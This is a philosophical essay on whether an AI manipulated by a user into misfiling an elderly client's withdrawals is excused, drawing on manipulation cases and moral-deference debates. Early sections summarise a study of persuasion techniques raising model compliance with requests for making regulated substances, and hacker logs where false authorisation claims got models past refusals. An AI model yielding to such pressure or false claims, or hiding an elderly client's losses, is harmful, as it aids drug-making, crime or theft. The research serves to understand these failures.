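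People give in to nagging partly because it is tiring and unpleasant. A language model loses no free time when a user keeps asking, so it is fair to ask whether any kind of pressure works on it. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a University of Pennsylvania study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven classic persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The researchers asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each technique, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed well with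 those of two human raters.

| Technique | Compliance with the control prompt | Compliance with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (consistency with earlier choices) | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning favours) | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (what other people do) | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
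| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose for every technique in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The size of each increase depended heavily on how the researchers worded the technique, so the sizes can't be used to rank the techniques. The overall figure applies only to borderline requests, because the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. *Call Me A Jerk*, an earlier study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), found a much larger rise, from about 33% to 72%. But that study used GPT-4o mini, an older model that did not reason first, and included an easier request, to insult the user.

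These techniques put pressure on the model without giving it moral reasons. Instructions for making a drug are no less dangerous because the person asking has complimented the model or once did it a favour. Authority and social proof are partial exceptions, because if respectable chemists often did ask such questions, that would be weak evidence that answering is harmless. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from training that rewards cooperative replies. The influence was sometimes visible, as when one model wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up".

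Version D is realistic, because the results show that a user can change a model's responses considerably without improving his argument at all. The results do not show whether the models' moral judgements changed.

### What attackers write

Criminals who want a model's help seem to rely on moral argument less than one might expect. In August 2026 Talos, the security company Cisco's research group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logs that include the instructions criminals and other hackers typed into AI tools. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

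Cisco Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model went along. It found no sophisticated tricks for getting past refusals. Claims to own the target equipment were among the most common, and many users described their work as authorised security testing. The analysis gives no counts, so "most of the time" is the analysts' impression. Some models objected, occasionally after they had already built what the user wanted. In one set of conversations, repeating that the work was legitimate was sometimes enough to get a reluctant model to continue, much as in version D.

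One log allows a close comparison of how an AI responded to an argument and to a lie. The operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked the AI whether it was legal to write to millions of people about their "account" on an old social site. The AI objected that many of them had never joined the site, so the message would mislead them. When the operator made a legal argument, the AI conceded the general point but kept its main objection. The operator then falsely claimed that the addresses belonged to the site's own former users, and the AI reversed itself, writing that "the ethical question evaporates". This is version C, with a weak plea of ignorance, because the AI had seen file names that pointed to other companies and invented an innocent explanation for them.

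If a one-line lie works, an attacker has little reason to construct a moral argument. But permission matters unusually much in computer security, where a test that owners pay for is a crime without their consent, so a false claim of permission is the obvious thing to try. When the AI already has the relevant facts, as in versions A and B, the user has little to try except moral argument. Hackers' logs are also unlikely to include many sincere users. The findings suggest that moral argument is a minor tool in cybercrime, but they are much weaker evidence about families, hospitals or offices.

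### Whether the user's sincerity can matter to the excuse

If manipulation is what excuses the AI, and Noggle is right that sincere people do not manipulate, then the AI has an excuse in version B but not in version A. That is very hard to accept, because in both versions the AI read the same words, had the same evidence and made the same mistake. Whether blame depends on what the filing reveals about the AI or on what one could reasonably have expected of it, the two versions are the same.

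Some philosophers would defend the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects one's responsibility. On such a view, the AI in version B might count as the nephew's instrument. But in version A he also set out to get a false entry and got it, and it is unclear why his believing the argument should make the AI any less his instrument. Todd asks whether nature could be the functional equivalent of a manipulator, and a variation on the bookkeeping case raises a similar doubt. Suppose the AI had found the family-money argument among the aunt's papers, in a letter written by someone long dead about another quarrel. Nobody would have been trying to influence the AI, but its error would be no more or less excusable than before.

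The nephew's intentions affect how much blame he deserves, but blaming him more does not make the AI less to blame. His intentions can also matter indirectly, because a user who cares only about results will try one argument after another and keep whichever works, which would change the conversation itself.

The message is a better basis for an excuse. A subtle fallacy is harder to catch than a crude one, and a user who conceals facts may give the AI an ordinary excuse of factual ignorance. Repeating an argument adds no new reason, so an AI that gives in to repetition needs to show that it could not have resisted. How far each of these excuses the AI also depends on the listener, since an argument that would fool a child might not fool a lawyer. The AI could therefore be excused by the message's effect on it, especially if it could no longer recognise the reasons for reporting the nephew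 or could no longer act on them. The quality of the message is evidence of how much resistance one could fairly expect.

Researchers who classify influence from transcripts already have to work largely this way. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence one another, defines manipulation as exploiting mental shortcuts and biases to undermine the other side's ability to decide for itself. A researcher who applied that definition to versions A and B would have to label them the same way, because the transcripts are identical.

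The victim of a con man may seem to deserve more sympathy than the follower of an honest crank because con men usually lie about facts or apply pressure. Those differences can support an excuse independently of the con man's insincerity. If the AI accepted the nephew's moral view simply on his word, his insincerity would also betray its trust, but whether it was reasonable to trust him depends on what it knew, which is the same in both versions. And if the AI in version B can plead moral ignorance, as Rosen would allow, so can the AI in version A.

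*An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation at all. That would matter less here than it seems to, because an account can be right about how the nephew behaved and still leave the AI's excuse undecided. The accounts classify his behaviour as follows:

| Is it manipulation? | A: sincere argument | B: insincere argument | C: lie about consent | D: repetition |
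|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if hiding his disbelief is enough | Yes | No |
| Noggle's 1996 trickery account | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he wants the AI to act against its judgement |
| Pressure | Only if it works as a guilt trip | Only if it works as a guilt trip | No | Yes |
| Klenk's indifference account | Only if he would have said anything that worked | Yes | Yes | Probably |

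## Whether being manipulated excuses the one who acts

Even if the nephew did manipulate the AI, whichever definition is used, a defender still has to explain why that should excuse the AI and what "he manipulated me" adds to older pleas such as "I didn't know" or "I couldn't help it". Philosophers have mostly studied this question as part of the debate about free will, using cases much stranger than this one.

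### Professor Plum and Beth

The best-known cases are four by Derk Pereboom, which Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes in full. In each, Professor Plum decides to murder a woman called White for his own advantage, and does so.

- Case 1: just before Plum starts to think the matter over, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have.
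- Case 2: neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would decide to kill White when these circumstances arose.
- Case 3: there are no neuroscientists. Plum's community trained him to reason this way, and finished before he was old enough to prevent or change it.
- Case 4: Plum had a normal upbringing, in a universe where past events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

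In all of these cases, Plum satisfies the leading accounts of how people could be responsible in a deterministic universe, because Pereboom gave him the features those accounts require. Plum is often selfish, so the murder is in character. He wants to kill White and approves of wanting to, but the desire is not irresistible. He would have refrained if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he usually does the right thing when his selfish reasons are weak.

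Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and he argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. It can't matter whether the neuroscientists did their work seconds or decades before the murder, so Plum is not responsible in Case 2. Pereboom sees no feature of Case 3 that would make Plum responsible there but not in Case 2. In Case 4 nobody shaped Plum on purpose, but Pereboom thinks the earlier verdicts never depended on other people's involvement. If a machine that had formed by chance put Plum in the same state, he would seem no more responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

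*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes at length Alfred Mele's case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but has concluded, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to identify the values that drive Ann, and brainwashers to implant them in Beth and erase her competing values. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and approves of it when she reflects. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

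The survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes another pair of cases from Mele. Chuck deliberately turned himself into a man who enjoys killing. Psychologists implant his values in Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, and the next day she murders a neighbour. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the murder he commits but that Sally is not responsible for hers.

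### Using the cases without settling determinism

Pereboom built his cases to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Mele used Beth's case to show that autonomy depends on an agent's history, but other philosophers have also used cases like hers against compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr reduce the usual argument to two premises. The first is that the manipulated agent is not responsible, and the second is that she does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. If both are true, no ordinary person in such a universe is responsible for anything.

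Only the second premise connects manipulation to determinism, so a reader can take Sally's case seriously without taking a side on whether determinism rules out responsibility. Many compatibilists agree that she is not responsible but deny that the rest of us are like her. The verdict doesn't depend on determinism either. In a variant that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, a brainwashed woman called Paru may kill one neighbour, kill the other or fall unconscious, and nothing determines which until the last moment. To many people she seems no more responsible than Sally. So the randomness in how a language model picks its words is no reason to set these cases aside.

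If determinism rules out responsibility and our universe is deterministic, the nephew is as blameless as the AI. Being manipulated then makes no difference to whether the AI is to blame, because wrongdoers whom nobody manipulated are blameless too.

Pereboom is also arguing only about what he calls basic desert, which means deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong. He denies that Plum deserves blame in this sense, but he leaves room for forward-looking forms of responsibility. He is not arguing against the thin blame that Altehenger, Menges and Schulte defend for AI, which judges an agent by what its act reveals. Other philosophers, though, have used manipulation cases against theories of that kind. In Sally's case, for example, the murder reveals values that she now really has, but it still seems unfair to hold them against her when psychologists installed them the night before.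 Altehenger and colleagues would answer as they did about the ruthless taxi driver, that cruel values are cruel wherever they came from. That seems right as a description of Sally on the afternoon of the murder, but few of her friends would think it described her fully.

### Holding the manipulated agent responsible

Some compatibilists accept that ordinary people are like Plum and conclude that Plum is responsible. Philosophers call this the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt gives the hardest version, on which responsibility depends only on the agent's state of mind at about the time of the act, not on how the agent came to be in that state.

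Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's steps backwards. He says that an open-minded person who starts with Case 4 has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, so she should be agnostic. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be agnostic about Case 1 as well, and Pereboom can't start from the judgment that Plum isn't responsible there. Pereboom answers that a person who considers the inquiry closed will carry her agnosticism back to Case 1, but a person who is still looking for something to settle the question can use Case 1 to settle it. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he concedes that a compatibilist with the opposite intuitions is not being irrational.

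Hard-liners also suggest that Plum may look innocent because we are so ready to blame the neuroscientists that we forget to blame him, although both can be fully to blame for the murder. To test this, philosophers remove the manipulator from the case. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who starts out as sweet as Sally did. While she sleeps, a freak electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values as Sally's changed. If Natalie still seems innocent after killing her neighbour, our readiness to blame a manipulator can't be the reason. Hard-liners have a better argument from the changes ordinary people go through. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson also ask us to consider the decision from the agent's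 point of view, but Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies, including theirs, fail.

The discomfort about blaming Plum may depend partly on who is blaming him. It would be outrageous for the neuroscientists to reproach him. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Patrick Todd argues that compatibilists can't explain why. They have to say that manipulated agents are responsible but that their manipulators lack the standing to blame them, and Todd thinks they can't account for the missing standing. He thinks a better explanation is that manipulated agents aren't blameworthy. Matt King objects that this would make it equally wrong for anyone to blame them, when the manipulator's blame is plainly worse than a stranger's. King's point fits the bookkeeping case well, since the nephew would be a hypocrite if he complained that the AI keeps dishonest books, but his cousin would not.

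If the hard line is correct, manipulation alone never excuses the one who acts. The AI's excuse would have to rest on its state when it filed the withdrawals, such as what it knew and what it could do.

### How an agent came by its values

Other compatibilists accept that Beth and Sally are not responsible and explain this by their histories. Mele's condition concerns values that an agent cannot shed, meaning she can do nothing to get rid of them or weaken them much. If she has such a value and did not arrange this herself, he calls it compelled and therefore not authentically hers. Beth's new devotion to work is compelled. Chuck's love of killing may be just as hard to shed by now, but it is not compelled, because he made it that way himself.

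John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible for an act only if the process that produced it meets two conditions. First, the process must be responsive to reasons, which means that the agent can recognise reasons for acting differently and that the same process would have led it to act differently in at least some situations where it had good reasons to. Second, the process must be the agent's own. Roughly, people make their way of deciding their own by coming to see themselves as agents whom others can fairly hold to account.

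Fischer uses the second requirement to distinguish Pereboom's first two cases. In Case 2, the neuroscientists intervened only at the start of Plum's life, so the reasoning he grew up with is his own. In Case 1, the button interferes with Plum's thinking as an adult, so the process that leads to the murder is not his own.

Pereboom replies that outside events often interfere with people's thinking. People behave badly after disappointing news, and studies suggest that they judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room, but we don't conclude that their reasoning is no longer their own. To rule out an irresistible urge created by the button, he imagines measuring selfishness in units. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units is the least that will ensure the murder, and they supply exactly 15. If Plum had received a pay rise that morning, it would have taken 16, and he would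 not have killed White. Plum's reasoning therefore still responds to his circumstances and belongs to him, but Pereboom continues to think he is not responsible.

But the more Pereboom makes the button resemble a bad smell, the easier it is to hold Plum responsible. He anticipates this objection, but can only repeat that the neuroscientists knew 15 units would guarantee the murder and then supplied them. Readers who think such a guarantee removes responsibility are probably already close to accepting incompatibilism.

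For the bookkeeping AI, reasons-responsiveness is the most useful idea in this debate because an investigator can test for it. She can take a copy of the conversation after the nephew's argument and add new facts, such as that the aunt's care home has given her notice or that he gambled the money away. If the AI then reports him, the process that produced the false entry could still respond to reasons against it. If the AI keeps entering "family support" even when he sells his aunt's house and leaves her on the street, the argument has taken away the AI's ability to respond to such reasons, at least for the rest of the conversation. Its defender then has a serious plea of incapacity, which would be just as strong if a software fault had caused the incapacity instead of an argument.

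Responding to one extreme fact would not prove much, since almost any system reacts to something. Jay Wallace's related condition requires a general ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them, which is closer to what we would want from a bookkeeper.

### Less blame instead of none

Manipulation may reduce blame without removing it. Patrick Todd introduced this idea in 2011 as an easier way to attack compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr explain his argument with another of Mele's characters, Ernie. A goddess called Diana creates the single cell from which Ernie will grow, and designs it so that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. Todd argues that an incompatibilist need only claim that an agent like Ernie is less to blame than he would otherwise be, not that he is blameless. If Ernie is like everyone else in a deterministic universe, then determinism lowers everyone's blame,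 which Todd thinks no compatibilist can accept.

Hannah Tierney replied that a compatibilist can accept that manipulation or determinism reduces responsibility, because reduced responsibility is still responsibility. Khoury's *Manipulation and Mitigation* (2013) argues that Tierney's reply fails on its own terms, but that Todd's argument fails too. Khoury constructs a parallel argument for compatibilism and maintains that Todd's is no stronger. Because Todd is the one objecting to compatibilism, his objection fails if the two arguments are equally strong.

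A defender of the AI still needs to know why manipulation should lower blame, and by how much. Montminy and Tinney think Plum is less to blame in Case 1 because the button made it harder for him to do the right thing. They measure this difficulty by imagining many situations much like the actual one, in which Plum has a chance to kill someone for gain, and asking how often he refrains. After the button is pressed, he refrains in relatively few of them.

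With an AI, investigators can run this measurement rather than imagine it. If copies of the AI report the nephew 98 times in 100 without his argument and 3 times in 100 with it, the argument has made reporting him much less likely. But a low number can't reduce blame by itself. Chuck very rarely passes up a chance to kill, and he is no less to blame for that. Difficulty in acting well reduces blame only if it comes from something other than the agent's own bad values, and we cannot tell from the figure of 3 in 100 whether the difficulty came from the force of the argument or from how little the AI cared about its client. The investigators would learn more by giving the same argument to other capable models. If most of them fall for it, the argument was hard to resist, but if only this AI does, the low number counts against it.

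In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr mentions a further possibility, that altering an adult's values makes her less blameworthy, while designing her from the start does not. Beth, whose values were altered, would be responsible, but less so than Ann, and Ernie, who was designed, would be fully responsible. For an AI, this would mean that only what happens after training can reduce its blame.

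### An argument passes through reasoning

The main obstacle to using Beth's case in the AI's defence is that the dean turned to brainwashing after persuasion had failed, while the nephew used only persuasion. In Cyr's version, Beth is a student who lets her friends down by skipping a camping trip, after her professor has had neuroscientists make her care more about her studies. If the professor had instead talked her out of the trip with a silly argument that serious people have no hobbies, her friends might be annoyed with him, but they could fairly blame her too. Cyr himself distinguishes the brainwashing case from the common kinds of manipulation, which rely on deception or play on a person's emotions.

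A critic could reply that persuasion and brainwashing are the same for a language model, because it processes all text with the same computation. On this view, the nephew has reprogrammed the AI for the length of the conversation, much as pressing the button in Case 1 reprogrammed Plum for the length of a decision.

A variation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the nephew had pasted in a meaningless string of characters that happened to make the AI lenient. That would be very like Case 1, because the string contains no reason that the AI could have considered and rejected. His actual argument was a claim about who owns a family's money. The AI could have asked why a shared fortune should leave one member without care, and a better bookkeeper would have. People also take in good arguments, bad arguments and insults through the same ears and the same brain, yet convincing someone is still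 different from drugging them.

The distinction does depend on how the argument worked. If the AI gives in to the family-money argument but not to a paraphrase of it, the AI was probably responding to the wording, and the argument worked more like the meaningless string. Version D is also closer to Case 1 than versions A and B are, because the twentieth repetition adds no reason to those given the first time. But it is even closer to the everyday influences in Pereboom's reply to Fischer. People who give in to nagging, like people who behave badly after bad news, are usually still responsible for what they do.

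Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all in Case 1 when the neuroscientists press the button, because their intervention is part of the process that produces his decision, and that ordinary deterministic causes do not have this effect. The nephew also intervenes deliberately just before the AI decides, but he gives it something to reason about and leaves the reasoning to it, as anyone does who asks a question.

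Pereboom might argue that a user can come close to guaranteeing what an AI will do. A patient user could try hundreds of arguments on copies of the same model until he found one that worked almost every time. He could then predict the AI's action nearly as well as the neuroscientists can predict Plum's. That would make the user more calculating, but it is much less clear that it would excuse the AI. If a man knows that his brother can never resist an appeal to family loyalty, and uses one to get a false alibi from him, the brother has still lied to the police.

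De Marco and Cyr note that debates about manipulation usually assume the manipulated agent knows what she needs to know, and ask only whether she had enough control. Sally knows what she is doing to her neighbour, and Plum's story doesn't depend on a mistake. But if the nephew's argument convinced the AI, the AI's main excuse is that it made a moral mistake. Deciding whether Plum or Sally is to blame doesn't settle whether to accept that excuse, as Rosen does, or reject it, as Harman does.

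### False facts and bad moral reasons

Cases in which a manipulator controls what an agent believes are a better match. The philosopher Todd Long has argued that an agent can still be responsible when a manipulator has fed him the information he acts on. In *Othello*, for example, Iago supplies false evidence that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. The reasoning from that evidence to murder is Othello's own, and he is to blame because killing her would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful. Iago's lies would excuse only acts that would have been justified if the lies were true, such as leaving her.

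Version C roughly passes this test, since the entry would have been fair if the aunt had consented. The AI's excuse in this version is ignorance of fact, and the nephew's manipulation adds nothing to it. The AI would have had the same excuse if a bank clerk had recorded her consent by mistake.

Rosen would extend this excuse to versions A and B, since he treats false moral beliefs like false beliefs about the facts. If a family's money really did belong to the whole family, the entry would have been correct there too, so the AI seems to have the same excuse as in version C. Harman would disagree, and one could defend her view with the case of Othello, who might make the same plea. Perhaps he believed that a betrayed husband may kill his wife. If that had been true, the murder would have been permissible, but hardly anyone would excuse the murder because he believed this, whether he grew up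 with the idea or got it from Iago.

Long's point that an agent remains responsible for its reasoning even when someone else supplies the material extends quite easily to moral arguments. A liar controls what the AI has to go on, and nothing in the records could show it that the aunt had not consented by telephone. A user who offers a moral argument adds one claim and leaves everything else in place, including the records, the order to report abuse and whatever the AI learned in training about theft and old age, so the AI has more to check his claim against than it would with a lie. If an agent can be responsible when a manipulator has chosen its facts, it can also be responsible when its facts are true and complete and he has only added a bad argument.

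The extension would fail if the user controlled nearly everything the AI read over a long period. An AI whose memory held months of conversations with the nephew, and none with anyone else, might come to accept his view of families without question. That would be more like Plum's upbringing in Case 3 than like a single argument about some withdrawals.

### The developer as manipulator

The developer, like the nephew, could play the part of the neuroscientists, since it gave the AI all its dispositions. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this alone prevents any robot from being responsible. Earlier critics had usually named some capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists answered that they would build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä want an objection that engineers can't meet by adding a capacity. They grant, for the sake of argument, that robots will one day be conscious,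 have emotions and reflect critically on their own values, but they argue that such robots still wouldn't be responsible.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's idea of compelled values to argue that robots are not responsible for acts rooted in the goals engineers give them. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values that it cannot shed. These values are compelled even though the agent had no earlier values for the devil to override. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position. Machine learning does not change this, because a robot needs a goal, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn anything, and engineers have to supply that goal. The goal guides everything the robot learns later, and the robot cannot shed it. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible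 as members of a team with humans either.

People also start life with drives they did not choose and cannot shed, such as hunger and the fear of pain. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of process that shaped an agent matters, and that engineering is the wrong kind. But they also say, following Mele, that a compelled value need not come from an agent. That makes it hard to see why evolution should be a better source than an engineer.

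Their story about a soldier's son offers a more promising answer. He adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of the killing and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change like this. But if that is the real difference, it concerns what robots can do, not where robots came from. They have also already granted that their imaginary robots can reflect on their values and adopt the best-supported ones.

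In *Designing Responsible Agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025), Gudmunsen replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen argues that the closest parallel in the free will literature is "design cases", in which someone fixes an agent's character from the start. Philosophers have several replies to these cases, and each allows for a responsible artificial agent. Some replies constrain the agent's designers more severely than others, which will make a responsible agent harder to build on some theories.

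The constraints on a designer would depend on which theory of responsibility is right. If Frankfurt is right, a designer has to get the agent's mind into the right state, by any method. Fischer would add that the agent's way of deciding must be its own, but he thinks Plum meets this requirement in Case 2, where neuroscientists programmed him from birth. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have a more demanding theory. They count a person as responsible only if the factor on which her act most reliably depends lies within her. To satisfy them, a designer would have to build a system whose acts depended more on its own deliberation than on the designer's choices.

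Gudmunsen's conclusion is about what is possible. The bookkeeping AI might not meet the requirements of any of these theories because it lacks some ability, but a developer could in principle add that ability.

Training resembles Cases 2 and 3 in that it is over before the agent can object. But the neuroscientists in Case 2 wanted White dead, whereas the developer wanted the AI to report people like the nephew. A dishonest developer who secretly trained the AI to overlook thefts by relatives would closely match Case 2. An ordinary developer is closer to the community in Case 3, which gave Plum a general way of reasoning and had no plans for White. Even that comparison is unfair to the developer, because Plum's community encouraged selfishness and violence. Plum killed because of his training, whereas the AI misfiled the withdrawals despite at least part of its own.

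In one respect the AI is worse off than Plum in Case 3, who had his adult life to reconsider what his community taught him. The AI's weights are fixed, so it has only the conversation. This difference matters most to anyone who thinks we are responsible for our characters because we could have improved them.

### If training has already removed responsibility

If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that robots are not moral agents, the AI is exempt from blame, but not because of the nephew's argument. It would be just as exempt if it had emptied the account on its own initiative.

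Their reasoning supports a narrower claim, because it covers only acts rooted in goals that engineers installed and the robot cannot shed. Whether the false entry was such an act depends on what went wrong. The AI's concern for its client was hardly impossible to shed if a few sentences about family were enough to weaken it. A trained tendency to please whoever is typing might be much harder to shed. If that tendency produced the entry, their argument fully applies, and the developer's role matters more than the nephew's. If the AI honestly weighed his argument and got the answer wrong, the link to an installed goal is weaker. Training might also reduce the AI's blame without removing all of it, which would leave some for manipulation to excuse.

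The AI's defender also cannot easily treat both the developer and the nephew as manipulators of the kind in these cases. Beth's story is disturbing because she had values of her own, refined over years, and the dean had them erased. The nephew did the same to the AI only if its concern for the aunt was its own before he came along, and that concern came from training. If training is a kind of brainwashing, he replaced one implanted attitude with another, and the AI lost nothing that was authentically its own. If training can give an AI values of its own, then Hakli and Mäkelä are wrong about designed agents, and the AI can be blameworthy when it lets a poor argument override those values.

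A defender who drops the comparison with Beth can still argue that the AI reasonably took the nephew's word on a moral question, could not see through his argument, or could not have resisted him. Each of these claims, if true, would also help excuse an agent whom nobody had manipulated.

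## When it is reasonable to rely on someone else's moral reasoning

Whether the AI was reasonable to rely on the nephew depends partly on whether it relied on his word or on the reason he gave. If he had said only "There's nothing wrong with this, trust me", he would have been giving moral testimony, a statement that an act is right or wrong which the speaker wants others to believe on his word. An AI that adopted his view because he held it, without grasping any reasons for it, would have deferred to him. In versions A and B he also gives a reason the AI can examine, that a family's money belongs to the whole family.

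The difference is less sharp than it looks. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) distinguish accepting only on someone's say-so that an act is wrong from also learning from the speaker what makes it wrong. Tobias Steinig holds that giving someone reasons is not testimony. He calls it argument when both people give reasons and instruction when mostly one does.

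The AI can work out for itself whether the nephew's conclusion follows from his premise, but he gives no support for the premise. If the AI accepts the premise because he states it with conviction, it has deferred to him about who owns the aunt's money, which is most of the question, even though the transcript looks like an argument.

### Taking a moral claim on trust

It isn't strange to believe a dentist about a tooth you can't see, but someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems to have skipped something, even if the friend is right. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains that Sarah McGrath turned this contrast into a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If such answers exist, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should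 be no stranger than deferring to a dentist.

The puzzle is about pure deference, in which the listener has the other relevant facts and lacks only the moral verdict. A new nurse who accepts a senior colleague's word that it would be wrong to send a patient home may be assuming that the colleague knows something about the patient that the nurse doesn't. The AI can't claim to have assumed this about the nephew, because it has the records and knows that his aunt never agreed.

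According to McGrath's *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, pure moral deference seems odd because a person who defers can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys other explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that testimony cannot pass it on, and that relying on testimony damages one's character. Hills is best known for arguing that people should instead seek moral understanding, which means grasping the reasons well enough to explain them and apply them to new cases. A bookkeeper who knows only that her manager calls secret withdrawals abuse will report this nephew, but she may not see anything wrong when another nephew has his aunt sign a loan agreement that the aunt can't read.

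These are good reasons to want more than testimony, but they are not reasons to ignore it. As *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out in reply to Hills, relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and disregarding a reliable adviser does not bring anyone closer to understanding. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) adds that when finding out a moral truth alone would be a substantial burden, a person should perhaps almost always defer, because otherwise she is likely to do something wrong. It would still be better if she knew without deferring.

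In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people are morally obliged, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes obliges them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose that a trainee bookkeeper would misjudge 30 in every 100 doubtful cases involving family money, and that a colleague who has worked on elder abuse for years would misjudge 5. If the trainee insists on thinking the cases through herself instead of deferring to her colleague, she will wrong six times as many clients.

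Others doubt that there is much to explain. According to McGrath, Paulina Sliwa thinks relying on someone else's moral judgment seems odd only because the cases are badly chosen. Few people object when someone who is too angry to judge a quarrel fairly asks a sensible friend. Williamson attributes the suspicion to a parochial preference for autonomy. McGrath defends her own explanation against both, partly with cases in which the adviser is artificial.

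Neither side of this debate gives the AI's defender much help. Enoch requires deference only to someone who is more likely to be right than the person deferring. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to the oddness of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. The nephew is worse placed than a peer because he gets the money. By taking his word on whether he may have it, the AI increased its risk of doing wrong, whereas Enoch recommends reducing that risk.

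### Whose judgement it becomes

Two human bookkeepers might both enter the withdrawals as family support, Dora because the family's solicitor told her it was fine and Arthur because the nephew's argument convinced him. If the aunt's daughter demands an explanation, Dora can only say whom she trusted. Arthur can defend the entry himself, and when his defence fails, his own view of what a nephew may do to his aunt has turned out to be wrong.

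So in one sense Arthur is more responsible for the judgement than Dora is. McGrath's account of right action suggests why. Because Dora deferred to the solicitor, her wrong answer is little evidence of how well she understands right and wrong, just as a right answer would have been. Arthur acted on a reason he had considered and accepted, so his entry reveals more about him. That makes a difference to blame if, as Arpaly thinks, blame depends on what an act reveals about the agent.

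A judgement can also start as someone else's and become one's own. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes deferential testimony from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can give a listener moral understanding. Most moral education must work somewhat like this. Parents tell a child that hitting is wrong long before the child can explain why, but once the child has grown up, we regard their opposition to hitting as their own.

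But Arthur is not necessarily more to blame than Dora. Dora is responsible for her choice of adviser, and she has a fairly good excuse if the solicitor was experienced and had nothing to gain. If she had taken the nephew's own word, she would have done worse than Arthur, who at least wanted a reason. Arthur's excuse depends on how hard the flaw was to see and how carefully he looked for it.

The AI in versions A and B is like Arthur only if it would still apply the argument with the roles swapped. If it would report the aunt for emptying her nephew's account, it has adopted the nephew's words without the view behind them. It is then like Dora if she had asked the nephew instead of the solicitor.

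Neither Arthur nor the AI can have understood why the withdrawals were acceptable, because they weren't. But Arthur probably felt just as he would have if he had understood.

### Resisting a convincing argument

Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough. That is usually a sensible shortcut, since nobody can investigate everything. But a manipulator who makes a set of beliefs feel clearer than it deserves can get people to stop inquiring too early. The nephew's principle is well suited to this because it explains, in one short sentence, all the months of withdrawals that the AI had to account for. A language model may feel nothing when this happens, but it faces the same danger if it stops examining the records as soon as it has a principle that fits them. A careful bookkeeper would go on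 to ask how the aunt will pay for her care, which the principle leaves out.

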